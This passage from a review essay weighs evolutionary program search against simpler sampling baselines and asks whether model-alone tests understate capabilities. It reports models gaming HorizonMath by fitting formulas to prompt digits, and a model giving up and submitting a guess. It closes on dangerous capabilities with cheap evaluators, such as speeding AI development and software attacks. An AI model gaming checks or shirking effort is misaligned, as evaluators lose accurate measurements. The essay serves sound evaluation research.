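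Romera-Paredes and colleagues report the comparison without evolution for this problem only. The full system found the smaller set I(12,7) in three of five runs, without any restriction to symmetric sets. Repeated sampling might have found it too, but they report no test of this, nor one for the 512-point cap set. The full system found that cap set in only four of 140 runs, so a fair comparison would need many runs of both versions.

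### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues tested "No evolution", their version of repeated sampling, on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem. They also tested "No context in the prompt", which gave the model no explicit background on the problem, on both. They ran their other three ablations, described earlier, only on matrix multiplication.

Novikov and colleagues present the results in two charts, with separate curves for the complete system and each reduced version. Each curve is the average of three independent runs. The complete system did best on both problems, and they conclude that every part they removed had contributed a "significant improvement". They don't report a statistical test.

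The horizontal axis shows the fraction of the computing budget spent, but Novikov and colleagues don't give the size of the budget. They say elsewhere that thousands of samples are enough for AlphaEvolve, which suggests that the version without evolution also had thousands of attempts. It is unclear how they divided the computing between the model and the evaluator. If running the programs used most of it, the two versions probably tested similar numbers of programs. If the model used most of it, the version without evolution could have generated more samples, because its prompts were probably shorter.

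The vertical axis is labelled only "Target metric (aggregated)". It combines results for different targets, such as different matrix sizes, and Novikov and colleagues don't give a score for each target. Readers therefore can't tell whether repeated sampling ever found a method with 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices, or an arrangement of 593 spheres. This matters a lot for matrix multiplication because AlphaEvolve's records beat the earlier ones by only one to three multiplications, so a small difference between two curves could account for all the records or none of them.

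Averaging over several targets can also make repeated sampling seem to have stalled. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts on any one problem, but the average over many problems falls much more slowly because most of the remaining failures come from the hardest ones. Suppose two problems have success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001 per sample. After 100 samples, the model has almost certainly solved the first, but the average chance of failure is 49.5%. After 1,000 samples, it is still 45%. A nearly flat curve for "No evolution" could therefore include some targets that the model reached easily.

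The "No evolution" version kept the evaluator, as the reduced version of FunSearch did. It could also still write a whole optimisation program that does its own numerical search, so a single good reply could lead to a strong result. A poor result for "No evolution" therefore means only that many separate attempts did worse than attempts that built on one another.

On the kissing number problem, though, AlphaEvolve's search heuristics normally start from the best arrangement of spheres found so far. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the heuristics in the "No evolution" condition could do the same. If they couldn't, the condition removed both the improved code and the improved arrangement. An experiment that kept the best arrangement but always showed the model the original program would show how much the stored code contributed.

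### Average results and best results

Both teams plotted averages over runs, but the version with the better average may not be the more likely one to set a record. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between clouds, EvoX had the lowest average score per run, 1.19, and AdaEvolve had the highest, 1.50. But EvoX's best run scored 1.82, the highest of any method, while AdaEvolve's best scored 1.59.

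These comparisons were between evolutionary methods, so they don't show that repeated sampling would overtake FunSearch or AlphaEvolve in the same way. But they show that three or five runs are too few to tell which version would do better over a long series of runs, like the 140 used to find the 512-point cap set.

Neither team tested the simplest search that keeps improvements, which stores only the best program so far and asks the model to rewrite it. That much memory is enough for the m/p total in the arithmetic. FunSearch with one island comes closest, but that island could still hold many clusters of programs. The two "no evolution" tests are evidence that building on earlier programs helps, at least on these three problems. They can't show how much of the gain requires a population, because both removed the population and the best program together.

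## Equal-budget comparisons with simpler search

Comparing a program database with simpler methods can test three claims. The first is that a search beats a single answer from the model, which almost any method with a good evaluator and hundreds of samples will do. The second is that a search that builds on its earlier results beats repeated sampling. The third and most demanding is that an elaborate database beats a simple memory, such as a record of only the best program.

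In 2026, several groups tested the claims about kept progress and elaborate databases by giving simpler methods the same budget as an evolutionary system. Developers seldom run this comparison themselves. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, in which Yang and Shi found that none of the evaluations included a random search with an equal budget.

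### Two simple methods against ShinkaEvolve

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with repeated sampling and sequential conditioned sampling on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. They used ShinkaEvolve because AlphaEvolve is closed. When ShinkaEvolve selects programs from its database to rewrite, it favours those that score highly and have not yet been rewritten often. Sequential conditioned sampling generated programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt showed three random working programs from the previous batch, with their scores. The search restarted from scratch after ten batches.

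All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. The budget paid for 500 to 800 ShinkaEvolve programs per problem. ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours per problem, while the simple methods took one to three hours because they can run many requests at once.

The table shows seven of the nine problems. The Heilbronn problem is the earlier one about placing 11 points in a triangle. AlphaEvolve's published results are included for reference because its budget was probably much larger.

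| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
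| Heilbronn problem | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Every method reached the same value on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve, which uses a program database, beat repeated sampling on five and lost on two. Against sequential sampling, which shows the model a few random earlier programs, it won three and lost four.

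Sequential sampling also beat repeated sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. This mildly supports keeping progress, even without favouring high scores.

On the kissing number, AlphaEvolve did far better than the other three methods, none of which got past 438 spheres. Mathematicians already had an arrangement of 592. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models often build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one. AlphaEvolve's heuristics start from the best arrangement found so far, which may explain more of its lead than its database does, since ShinkaEvolve also has a database and came last.

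They also tried OpenEvolve, which often crashed with Gemini models. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, it completed runs of 300 programs on six problems and generally ranked below the other methods. It reached 348 spheres, and its circle packing scored 2.541, the same as the simple grid. The different models and budget make this comparison less even.

### Hints and problem formulations

ShinkaEvolve's own prompt for the circle-packing problem includes the target score and a good deal of advice, such as using circles of different sizes, placing them carefully at corners and edges, and using the SLSQP optimisation method. In Gideoni and colleagues' runs, ShinkaEvolve found its best-known packing three times out of three with this prompt, and once out of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge.

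Six runs is a small sample. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with hints would be among the successes 20% of the time. But when the researchers also gave the expert prompt to the simple methods, repeated sampling worsened from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tended to make.

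Repeated sampling did better with different advice. In an earlier version of the study, the prompt included code that computes the exact best radii for any given centres, and 1,000 samples were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's packing. If a paper gives its new system a carefully tuned prompt and its baseline a plain one, part of the reported gain may come from the prompt.

The formulation of a problem can matter even more. The uncertainty inequality, for example, concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative. Under certain conditions, the product of these two distances cannot fall below some constant, so the product for any function that meets the conditions is an upper limit on that constant.

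Mathematicians had built their example from four Hermite polynomials and reached a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the study adjusted the weights of the same four polynomials and reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482. This human-made change improved the bound roughly 20 times as much as any of the searches had with four polynomials.

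Narrowing the search space had the opposite effect. When the function in Erdős's minimum overlap problem was limited to ten steps, all three methods stopped at 0.3824, compared with about 0.381 before. For circle packing with no radius above 0.1, the paper reports 2.514 for every method. The simple grid obeys that limit and scores 2.541, so the reported figure is probably a misprint with two digits swapped.

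Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space limits how good a result can be, and that simple and complex methods reach that limit about equally well. This fits the uncertainty inequality, where the program has only a handful of numbers to choose, but not the kissing number, where every method they ran stopped far below a known solution. A better search could still have produced a much better result there.

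### Noisy scores and short contests

A search can also appear to make progress because its evaluator is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with scaffolds for the AIME mathematics competition. A scaffold is a program that makes a series of model calls and combines them into one answer. These scaffolds could call GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per question. The researchers searched for scaffolds with ShinkaEvolve, with an evolutionary system called ADAS, and with repeated sampling. They selected one scaffold from each method by its accuracy on the 30 questions from 2024, then tested them on the questions from 2025.

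All three did worse on the new questions than a plain majority vote, which needs no search. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two tests, compared with about 5 for the majority vote.

Luck can explain much of the difference. The searches evaluated each scaffold three times per question. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the measured accuracy to 0.5 points would take more than 60 evaluations per question, so with three it is at least 2.2 points. Among 50 equally good scaffolds, the highest-scoring one would then appear about 5 points better than it was. If the 2025 questions were also about 5 points harder, as the majority vote suggests, the total drop would be about 10 points.

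When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times per question, the scaffold from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating the one from repeated sampling. Improving the evaluator helped more than improving the search. With an evaluation cascade that retested only the top 20% of scaffolds, repeated sampling found one that did about as well as a majority vote among ten answers. The cascade costs about half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly.

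Two other tests used scores with much less noise. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve wasted samples on edits where complete rewrites would have worked better, or that its step-by-step search followed poor early ideas. A database also has little time to accumulate useful programs when the budget is only 50.

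The other test compared sequential sampling and repeated sampling with AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for machine-learning competitions. It used ten Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics processor for each. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, while repeated sampling beat it on only two. Sequential sampling scored well enough for a silver medal or better in five competitions, compared with three for AIDE.

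New programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had the model read the errors and repair its code repeatedly. Even their "repeated sampling" method therefore had some feedback. It still did poorly, which suggests that seeing earlier solutions helped here. Sequential sampling's results suggest that choosing those solutions by score was not essential.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

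Evolutionary prompts cost more, which a budget in dollars accounts for but a budget in programs does not. When Oved and colleagues compared methods at equal tokens, evolution's lead on mathematical problems came mostly from the Heilbronn problem, where all three evolutionary methods scored 23% to 28% higher than repeated sampling with GPT-5-mini.

In the other 12 combinations of task and method, the lead was 5% or less. OpenEvolve scored about 1% below repeated sampling on the task of planning data transfers between clouds, though that difference could be due to chance.

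Two of the evolutionary methods led by 4% on circle packing. That lead is larger than it sounds, because the best-known packing is only 3.7% better than the simple grid. Doubling the number of independent samples did not improve the packing from repeated sampling. The lead is therefore good evidence that keeping progress helped.

The paper presents its margins as lower bounds. The comparison ends where the independent samples run out, at about a fifth of the computation recorded for the evolutionary methods. By then, repeated sampling had nearly stopped improving, while the evolutionary scores were still rising.

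On a task about scheduling database transactions, the evolutionary method AdaEvolve led repeated sampling by only 2% when Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300 transactions. Before this correction, AdaEvolve seemed to score five times as high as repeated sampling, but its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the transactions.

They think the Heilbronn problem differs because it allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good and cost much less. This matches the calculation of how much a search gains by keeping its progress.

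### Keeping only the best program

Beck and colleagues built Hill Sampling, the simplest search that keeps its progress. It stores one program and its score. In each round, the model writes N separate rewrites of the stored program, and the best one replaces it if its score is at least as high. For example, if the stored program scores 2.60 and the best of 512 rewrites scores 2.59, the next 512 prompts contain the same program again. If the best rewrite scores 2.60, it replaces the stored program, so the code can change even while the score stays the same.

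Hill Sampling used the open model gpt-oss-20b to produce the circle packing that beat the best result in earlier papers by a few billionths. The run took 14 rounds of 512 samples, or 7,168 programs, and about four and a half hours on eight graphics processors. A version without the usual hints and starting code reached the same score. ShinkaEvolve's record run lasted only 150 generations, so Hill Sampling may need many more samples. However, Hill Sampling used a small model and was designed for simplicity rather than to use the fewest samples.

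The record shows that an excellent packing can be found without a population. Beck and colleagues did not run ShinkaEvolve or OpenEvolve with gpt-oss-20b, so their work doesn't establish how well the same model would have done with a population.

The comparison of Hill Sampling with repeated sampling used the same model and the same number of samples for both, with three runs of each version. In repeated sampling, every prompt asked for a rewrite of the original program. Each Hill Sampling prompt also contains just one program, so the difference in token use between the two methods is probably much smaller than it would be with a database that shows several programs per prompt.

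On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, repeated sampling did well on average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best. Removing the starting program made Hill Sampling much worse on this problem but made no difference on circle packing.

The methods showed no clear difference on the problem about sums and differences of sets. Every method had a run that reached 1.1095, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve had stopped at the same value in Gideoni and colleagues' tests, so searches may often get stuck there. Beck and colleagues partly blame their starting code, which searched only numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can extend into the millions. As with the uncertainty inequality, knowing where to look helped more than the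 choice of search method. A separate run with gpt-oss-20b, no starting code and a hint about sparse sets reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score.

### Adding variety to a simple search

A population gives the model varied programs to work on. Beck and colleagues tested another source of variety: altering the model itself. They made 64 versions of it in pairs. For each pair, they added small random numbers, such as 0.0002, to all the model's weights to make one version and subtracted the same numbers to make the other. Each version then wrote programs for the evaluator to score.

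One method, evolution strategies, used those scores to train the model by shifting its weights after each round towards the changes that had scored well. On circle packing, this raised the average score, but the best program came from the version that only tried random changes and never shifted the weights.

Ordinary sampling from the unaltered model did better than randomly changing its weights, so sampling seems to have produced more useful variety. Some of these tests used only one run per setting, so they are better evidence for the broad ranking than for small differences.

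Beck and colleagues also added features of larger systems to Hill Sampling on the minimum overlap problem. They tried keeping several of the best programs, adding random or unusual ones, showing several programs in one prompt, and dividing the search into 64 sub-populations. Each change made the results worse, as did showing the model the output from running its code. This is direct evidence against the claim that elaborate databases beat simple memory, but it comes from a single problem.

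Gupta and colleagues tested the same claim much more broadly. Their baseline also rewrites the best program in every round. They turned it into OpenEvolve one step at a time. First they chose parents from several top programs, then they sometimes picked a random earlier program, and then they ran more rounds with fewer rewrites in each. In the last steps, they added a MAP-Elites grid, extra programs in the prompt, and islands. In another series, they turned the baseline into TTT-Discover's search method, without its training.

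Testing all 30 designs with four models on circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and the second autocorrelation inequality took more than 3.1 million samples. For each combination of model and problem, every design had the same number of samples per run. Each design had five runs and the baseline had 30 or 100, enough for a good estimate of how much the baseline's results vary by chance.

No design was significantly better than the baseline overall. The most promising one rewrote the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program 20% of the time. In 91% of resampled comparisons, its best results beat the baseline's on most of the 12 combinations. Its p-value was 0.023, which would usually count as significant, but with 30 designs, one or two would look significant by luck. Correcting for the number of designs raised the p-value to 0.68.

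The complete OpenEvolve design beat the baseline on most combinations in only 3% of the resampled comparisons, the lowest share of any design, though it helped gpt-oss-20b on the Heilbronn problem. Simply keeping more of the top programs gave no significant gain on any combination.

Since the best design depended on the model and the problem, Gupta and colleagues also tried choosing it during the search. They started 12 searches with different designs, then kept the best five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. Together, the searches used the same budget as five complete runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline and 82.49% for five runs of a randomly chosen design.

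Nearly 90% of the gain over the baseline came from the Heilbronn problem, where Oved and colleagues had also found the largest benefit from evolution. On that problem, three of the four models did better with the mixture of designs and one did worse. Mixing designs can therefore help, but there was little reason to do it on the other two problems.

### A shared database of unfinished proofs

These studies mostly used cheap models and small budgets. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more expensive comparison in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs in Lean. They ran its most elaborate version on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

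In that version, ten agents share a database inspired by AlphaEvolve's. It stores unfinished proofs, with markers where steps are missing. Because Lean cannot score these, a cheaper model repeatedly ranks seven of them at a time by how clear, plausible and new they are. The system turns these rankings into chess-style ratings and picks parents from the 64 highest-rated proofs, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The agents can also send missing steps to AlphaProof, a separate system trained to prove theorems.

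In the basic version, each agent edits its own proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. At the end of a session, it writes a note on what it has learned and continues from there in the next. Several agents can work at the same time, but they share nothing.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a single basic agent 100 times on each of the nine solved problems, and it solved all nine. The elaborate version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the rest. It used both the database and AlphaProof, so the savings can't be attributed to the database alone. A version with AlphaProof but no database was also cheaper than the basic agent on problem 125.

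The comparison favoured the elaborate version because it covered only problems that version had already solved. If any of these problems had required the database, the basic version should have failed on those. The researchers did not try the basic version on the other 344 problems, so it might also have solved some that the elaborate version missed.

The model mattered more than the database. The basic version solved none of the nine problems with either of two smaller Gemini models. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the elaborate version when planning the main run because simple agents did poorly on competition problems at the time. They credit the basic version's later success to stronger models and Lean's feedback, and expect the database's remaining advantage on hard problems may shrink as models improve.

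The basic version differs from repeated sampling, however, because each agent keeps its latest proof, its notes and the error messages. Its success therefore isn't evidence against keeping progress, but it is evidence against the need for a shared population, at least on problems where an evaluator can identify the exact line that fails.

### Small budgets, single runs and a closed system

Most of these budgets may have been too small to show the benefit of a program database. FunSearch drew about a million samples, while Gupta and colleagues used 160 to 1,600 per run, and Beck and colleagues point out that none of those runs reached AlphaEvolve's scores. Variety may help only after a simple search has got stuck. In ThetaEvolve's tests, larger databases began to overtake the smallest only after about 20,000 programs, which fits this explanation.

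Gideoni and colleagues answer that their budgets were at least as large as usual in the field. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run, for example, cost about $12. They also cite AlphaProof Nexus as evidence that simple methods stay competitive at hundreds of dollars per problem. Hill Sampling was still improving its solution to the minimum overlap problem after 70 rounds, or nearly 36,000 samples. But none of these studies compared an elaborate database with a one-program memory in runs of a million samples, so the objection that the budgets were too small still applies to searches as long as FunSearch's.

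Chance may also have affected the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, who ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of the nine mathematical problems because running all the methods cost more than $70 per problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues show how much results can vary between runs. On circle packing, OpenEvolve averaged 2.547 per run, barely above the simple grid, but the best of its 40 runs reached 2.623.

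Repeating the nine-problem comparison could therefore change several of its winners. Results are similarly uncertain when developers report one successful run of a new system. Gupta and colleagues' results are less uncertain because they ran the baselines many times, although five runs of each design could still miss a modest improvement.

A longer run is also not always the best use of a larger budget. Oved and colleagues found that with a budget of 8,000 programs on a task about serving language models, the evolutionary method EvoX did best with 32 runs of 60 programs each, less than a quarter of the budget. Longer runs added nothing. A fair test of a database therefore has to let it restart too, since one long run may give its worst result.

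AlphaEvolve's database may be better than the open ones, and this objection is the hardest to answer. On the kissing number and on sums and differences of sets, AlphaEvolve did much better than every method that Gideoni and colleagues ran. AlphaProof Nexus offers closer evidence about AlphaEvolve's database because Google DeepMind built both, but the Nexus database ranks unfinished proofs by a model's ratings instead of a measured score. A direct test would run AlphaEvolve with a single stored program in place of its database, keeping the same models, prompts, evaluator and budget. Only Google can run that test, and it has not published one.

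## What a test of the model alone can establish

People often test a language model to find out what others could do with it. In a model-alone test, the model attempts a task without a program database, under stated limits on attempts, tools and feedback. If it fails, testers may conclude that nobody could complete the task with those weights. Program searches are a good check on that conclusion because they keep the weights fixed and change only what surrounds them.

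### From a failed test to a ceiling

Suppose V(s) is the best result that a procedure s gets from a fixed set of weights. The procedure includes the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools, the evaluator and any database. What people could achieve with the weights is the largest V(s) among all the procedures they can afford. A test measures only one procedure, so

V(test) ≤ max V(s).

A pass therefore shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows a limit on its ability only if no practical procedure would do much better than the one tested. That claim needs its own evidence.

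Chance alone can make that claim false. If a model fails n independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with those failures, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 3/n when n is large. One failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, and 100 failures with a rate of up to 3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. To be confident that someone with N attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs to see about 58N failures. Ruling out a person who tries ten times takes about 580.

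Even then, the limit applies only to repeated attempts with the same prompt. A search that keeps partial progress changes the prompt, so failures with the original prompt put no upper limit on its chance of success.

### Same weights, different result

To refute the inference that nobody could do a task with a model that failed it, a study must show that the model failed under the test's protocol and that the same weights later succeeded with a search. The refutation holds even if the failure was bad luck, but luck does affect how much credit the search deserves.

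The best-known records don't meet this standard. Repeated sampling from the same Gemini models might have matched AlphaEvolve's records, and TTT-Discover changed its model's weights. ShinkaEvolve beat repeated sampling in Gideoni and colleagues' tests, but those results don't meet the standard either, because ShinkaEvolve divided its calls among three Gemini 2.5 models while the simpler methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

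Other comparisons do qualify. In FunSearch's ablation, the same frozen model found a full admissible set only with evolution. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched AlphaEvolve on the Heilbronn problem only when its prompts included earlier programs. Beck and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 12,800 independent attempts at circle packing in each of three runs, and no attempt reached the score that the same model reached with Hill Sampling.

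How much such a failure matters depends on the score required. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests on circle packing, repeated sampling came within 0.15% of the record, which would be enough for anyone who just needed a good packing.

Success is easier to judge when the task is a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures from the collection of Erdős problems. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. The models worked as agents with a Lean installation, other mathematical software, a memory for notes and an offline library of 476,000 papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, and the other four resolved none.

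Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the same version of GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different agent set-up. It resolved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
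| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture during the main test, but Adamczewski and Bloom counted the attempt as a failure because it exceeded the cost limit by $105. It could do so only because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices and the test software had charged about half the true rate.

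The extra successes were expensive, with all the attempts together costing over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. The other 63 conjectures are still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of them. It may still be able to resolve some, because a conjecture that it resolves one time in three would remain unresolved after three attempts 30% of the time.

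### Five sources of the gap

A search can beat a single answer for at least five reasons, and a tester can account for each without building a program database.

| Source of the gain | How a test could include it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | Allow as many attempts as a determined user could afford | Someone may have a larger budget |
| Access to an evaluator | Score every attempt and count the best | Someone may have a better evaluator |
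| Kept partial progress | Put the best attempt so far into the next prompt | A varied population may occasionally do better |
| Human problem formulation | Have experts write the prompt, starting code and rules | Another expert may find a better formulation |
| Ordinary computation | Run the model's programs for as long as a search would | Someone may have faster or more computers |

The gain can't be split into fixed shares between its sources, because the effect of each depends on the others. In the earlier example, a program needs three improvements, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any one sample. Allowing 1,000 scored samples gives only a 0.1% chance of success, and then keeping partial progress raises it to 99.7%. In that order, keeping progress accounts for nearly all of the gain. In the opposite order, the extra samples account for all of it, because keeping progress adds nothing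 when the model gets only one sample.

Ordinary computation and the way people formulate the problem can contribute a lot even in a test with one reply. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems, all but ten of which were unsolved when chosen. One problem is to slide 128 thin triangles so that they cover the least area. AlphaEvolve had reached an area of 0.1148. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a single program that reached 0.1091, 4.9% less.

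That program tries five starting patterns and keeps the most promising. It then moves the triangles in large groups, then in smaller ones, and keeps each change that reduces the estimated area. The model supplied this search heuristic in one reply, and ordinary computation carried out the search. The prompt had already reduced the geometry to a choice of 128 numbers and stated the score to beat.

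Human formulation contributed even more to a result about Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(k,k) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees that either k of them all know one another or k of them are all strangers. Mathematicians had shown that R(k,k) grows no faster than about 3.7992ᵏ. They had also proved that any formula satisfying certain conditions gives an upper limit on this growth, and the prompt listed those conditions. GPT-5.4 Pro added one term to the mathematicians' own formula and lowered the base from 3.7992 to 3.6961. The result is new, but the test would have been much harder if it had posed only the original question about parties.

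### The case that tests greatly understate models

HorizonMath gives each model one attempt per problem, except that GPT-5.4 Pro got a second attempt at problems it solved on its first, in case it could find a larger improvement. A single attempt is the weakest basis for estimating the most a model can do, and some of the failures look like a lack of effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 31,300 tokens on problems with known solutions that it got wrong, but only 19,900 on the most difficult unsolved ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped sooner on the hardest problems. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it was going to fail and submitted a guess, although the prompt set no time limit.

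The results in *FrontierMath Erdős* support the same conclusion. In a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra resolved only two of the five conjectures it is now known to be able to resolve, even with tools, a proof checker and $300 of computing. It would probably have resolved fewer if the test had asked for just one written answer.

More elaborate software around a model does not always raise its score. On HorizonMath, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13 problems at its highest reasoning setting and ten at a lower setting inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Codex, 50 of its answers gave the right number but broke the rules, for example by fitting a formula to the digits in the prompt, compared with 16 in the other run. The runs differ in both reasoning effort and software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Codex, but it shows that a score can depend on what the evaluator accepts as well as on what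 the model can find.

### The case for many scored attempts

A more moderate view is that most of the gap closes once a test allows many attempts and scores them all. The equal-budget comparisons support this for most problems. So does AlphaProof Nexus, whose basic version proved the same nine formal statements of Erdős problems as the version with a shared database. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. This makes the results less important mathematically, but the comparison is still relevant because both versions had to prove the same statements.

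Adamczewski and Bloom also cite OEIS Open, a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences. On it, a basic agent did as well as two others, one with an offline library and one that could delegate work and keep notes.

The Heilbronn and circle-packing results provide much stronger evidence for the case where later attempts can build on earlier ones. The best-supported claim is therefore that many scored attempts, with some memory of earlier ones, close most of the gap at budgets of up to a few hundred dollars per problem.

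### Whether better models close the gap

The gap may also shrink as models improve. On the triangle problem, one reply from GPT-5.4 Pro beat a record that AlphaEvolve had set by searching with older models. In all, GPT-5.4 Pro produced new results on three of HorizonMath's unsolved problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on the same three and on three harder ones. Most of the tested models still scored below 10% on the whole benchmark, and the best score was 11.5%.

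These results show that newer models can do more in one attempt. They don't measure how much an evolutionary search would add, because Wang and colleagues did not run one with the same models. AlphaEvolve might also have found an area below 0.1091 if GPT-5.4 Pro had written the programs.

Recent AI proofs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a *Scientific American* report that this took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing power. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another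 17 hours.

A month later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average computing use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

OpenAI apparently used the same internal model for the swarm and the single agents, so the change reflects the problems and the effort spent on them, and isn't evidence that better models no longer need elaborate searches. The October results show how much one agent can achieve without a program database. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, and the rest are general proofs, for which a program database is poorly suited.

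Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so about 9% yielded a result. One of the most important results in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where they could lie. This result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. These figures don't show how many of the remaining roughly 3,600 problems would have yielded a result with the same extra effort.

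OpenAI disclosed less about an earlier set of ten results, announced in August 2026. It reported that each cost under $2,000 but, as Willison (2026) observed, didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. A list of proofs that omits the failures can't show what a standard test would have found. For the October release, OpenAI published the number of problems, but it published the prompts for only ten results.

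The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 depended on a person as well as a model, so a test of Claude alone would have left out part of the work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

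The gap therefore narrows most clearly on problems that stay the same while models improve. Testers usually replace a benchmark once models can solve it, and a new gap can open on harder problems. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in Adamczewski and Bloom's tests, still more than doubled its results with more attempts and money.

### Which dangerous capabilities have an evaluator

Tests of the model alone are most likely to understate capabilities whose results can be scored accurately, on a graded scale and with little compute. Among the capabilities that concern safety researchers, speeding up AI development is the clearest case. A computer can time training code and measure how well the resulting model predicts text, and AlphaEvolve has already shortened the training of Gemini in this way. Some software attacks are also easy to check, because an attacker can test them repeatedly on a private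 copy of the target. These attacks often either succeed completely or fail, but a partial effect such as a crash can guide the search.

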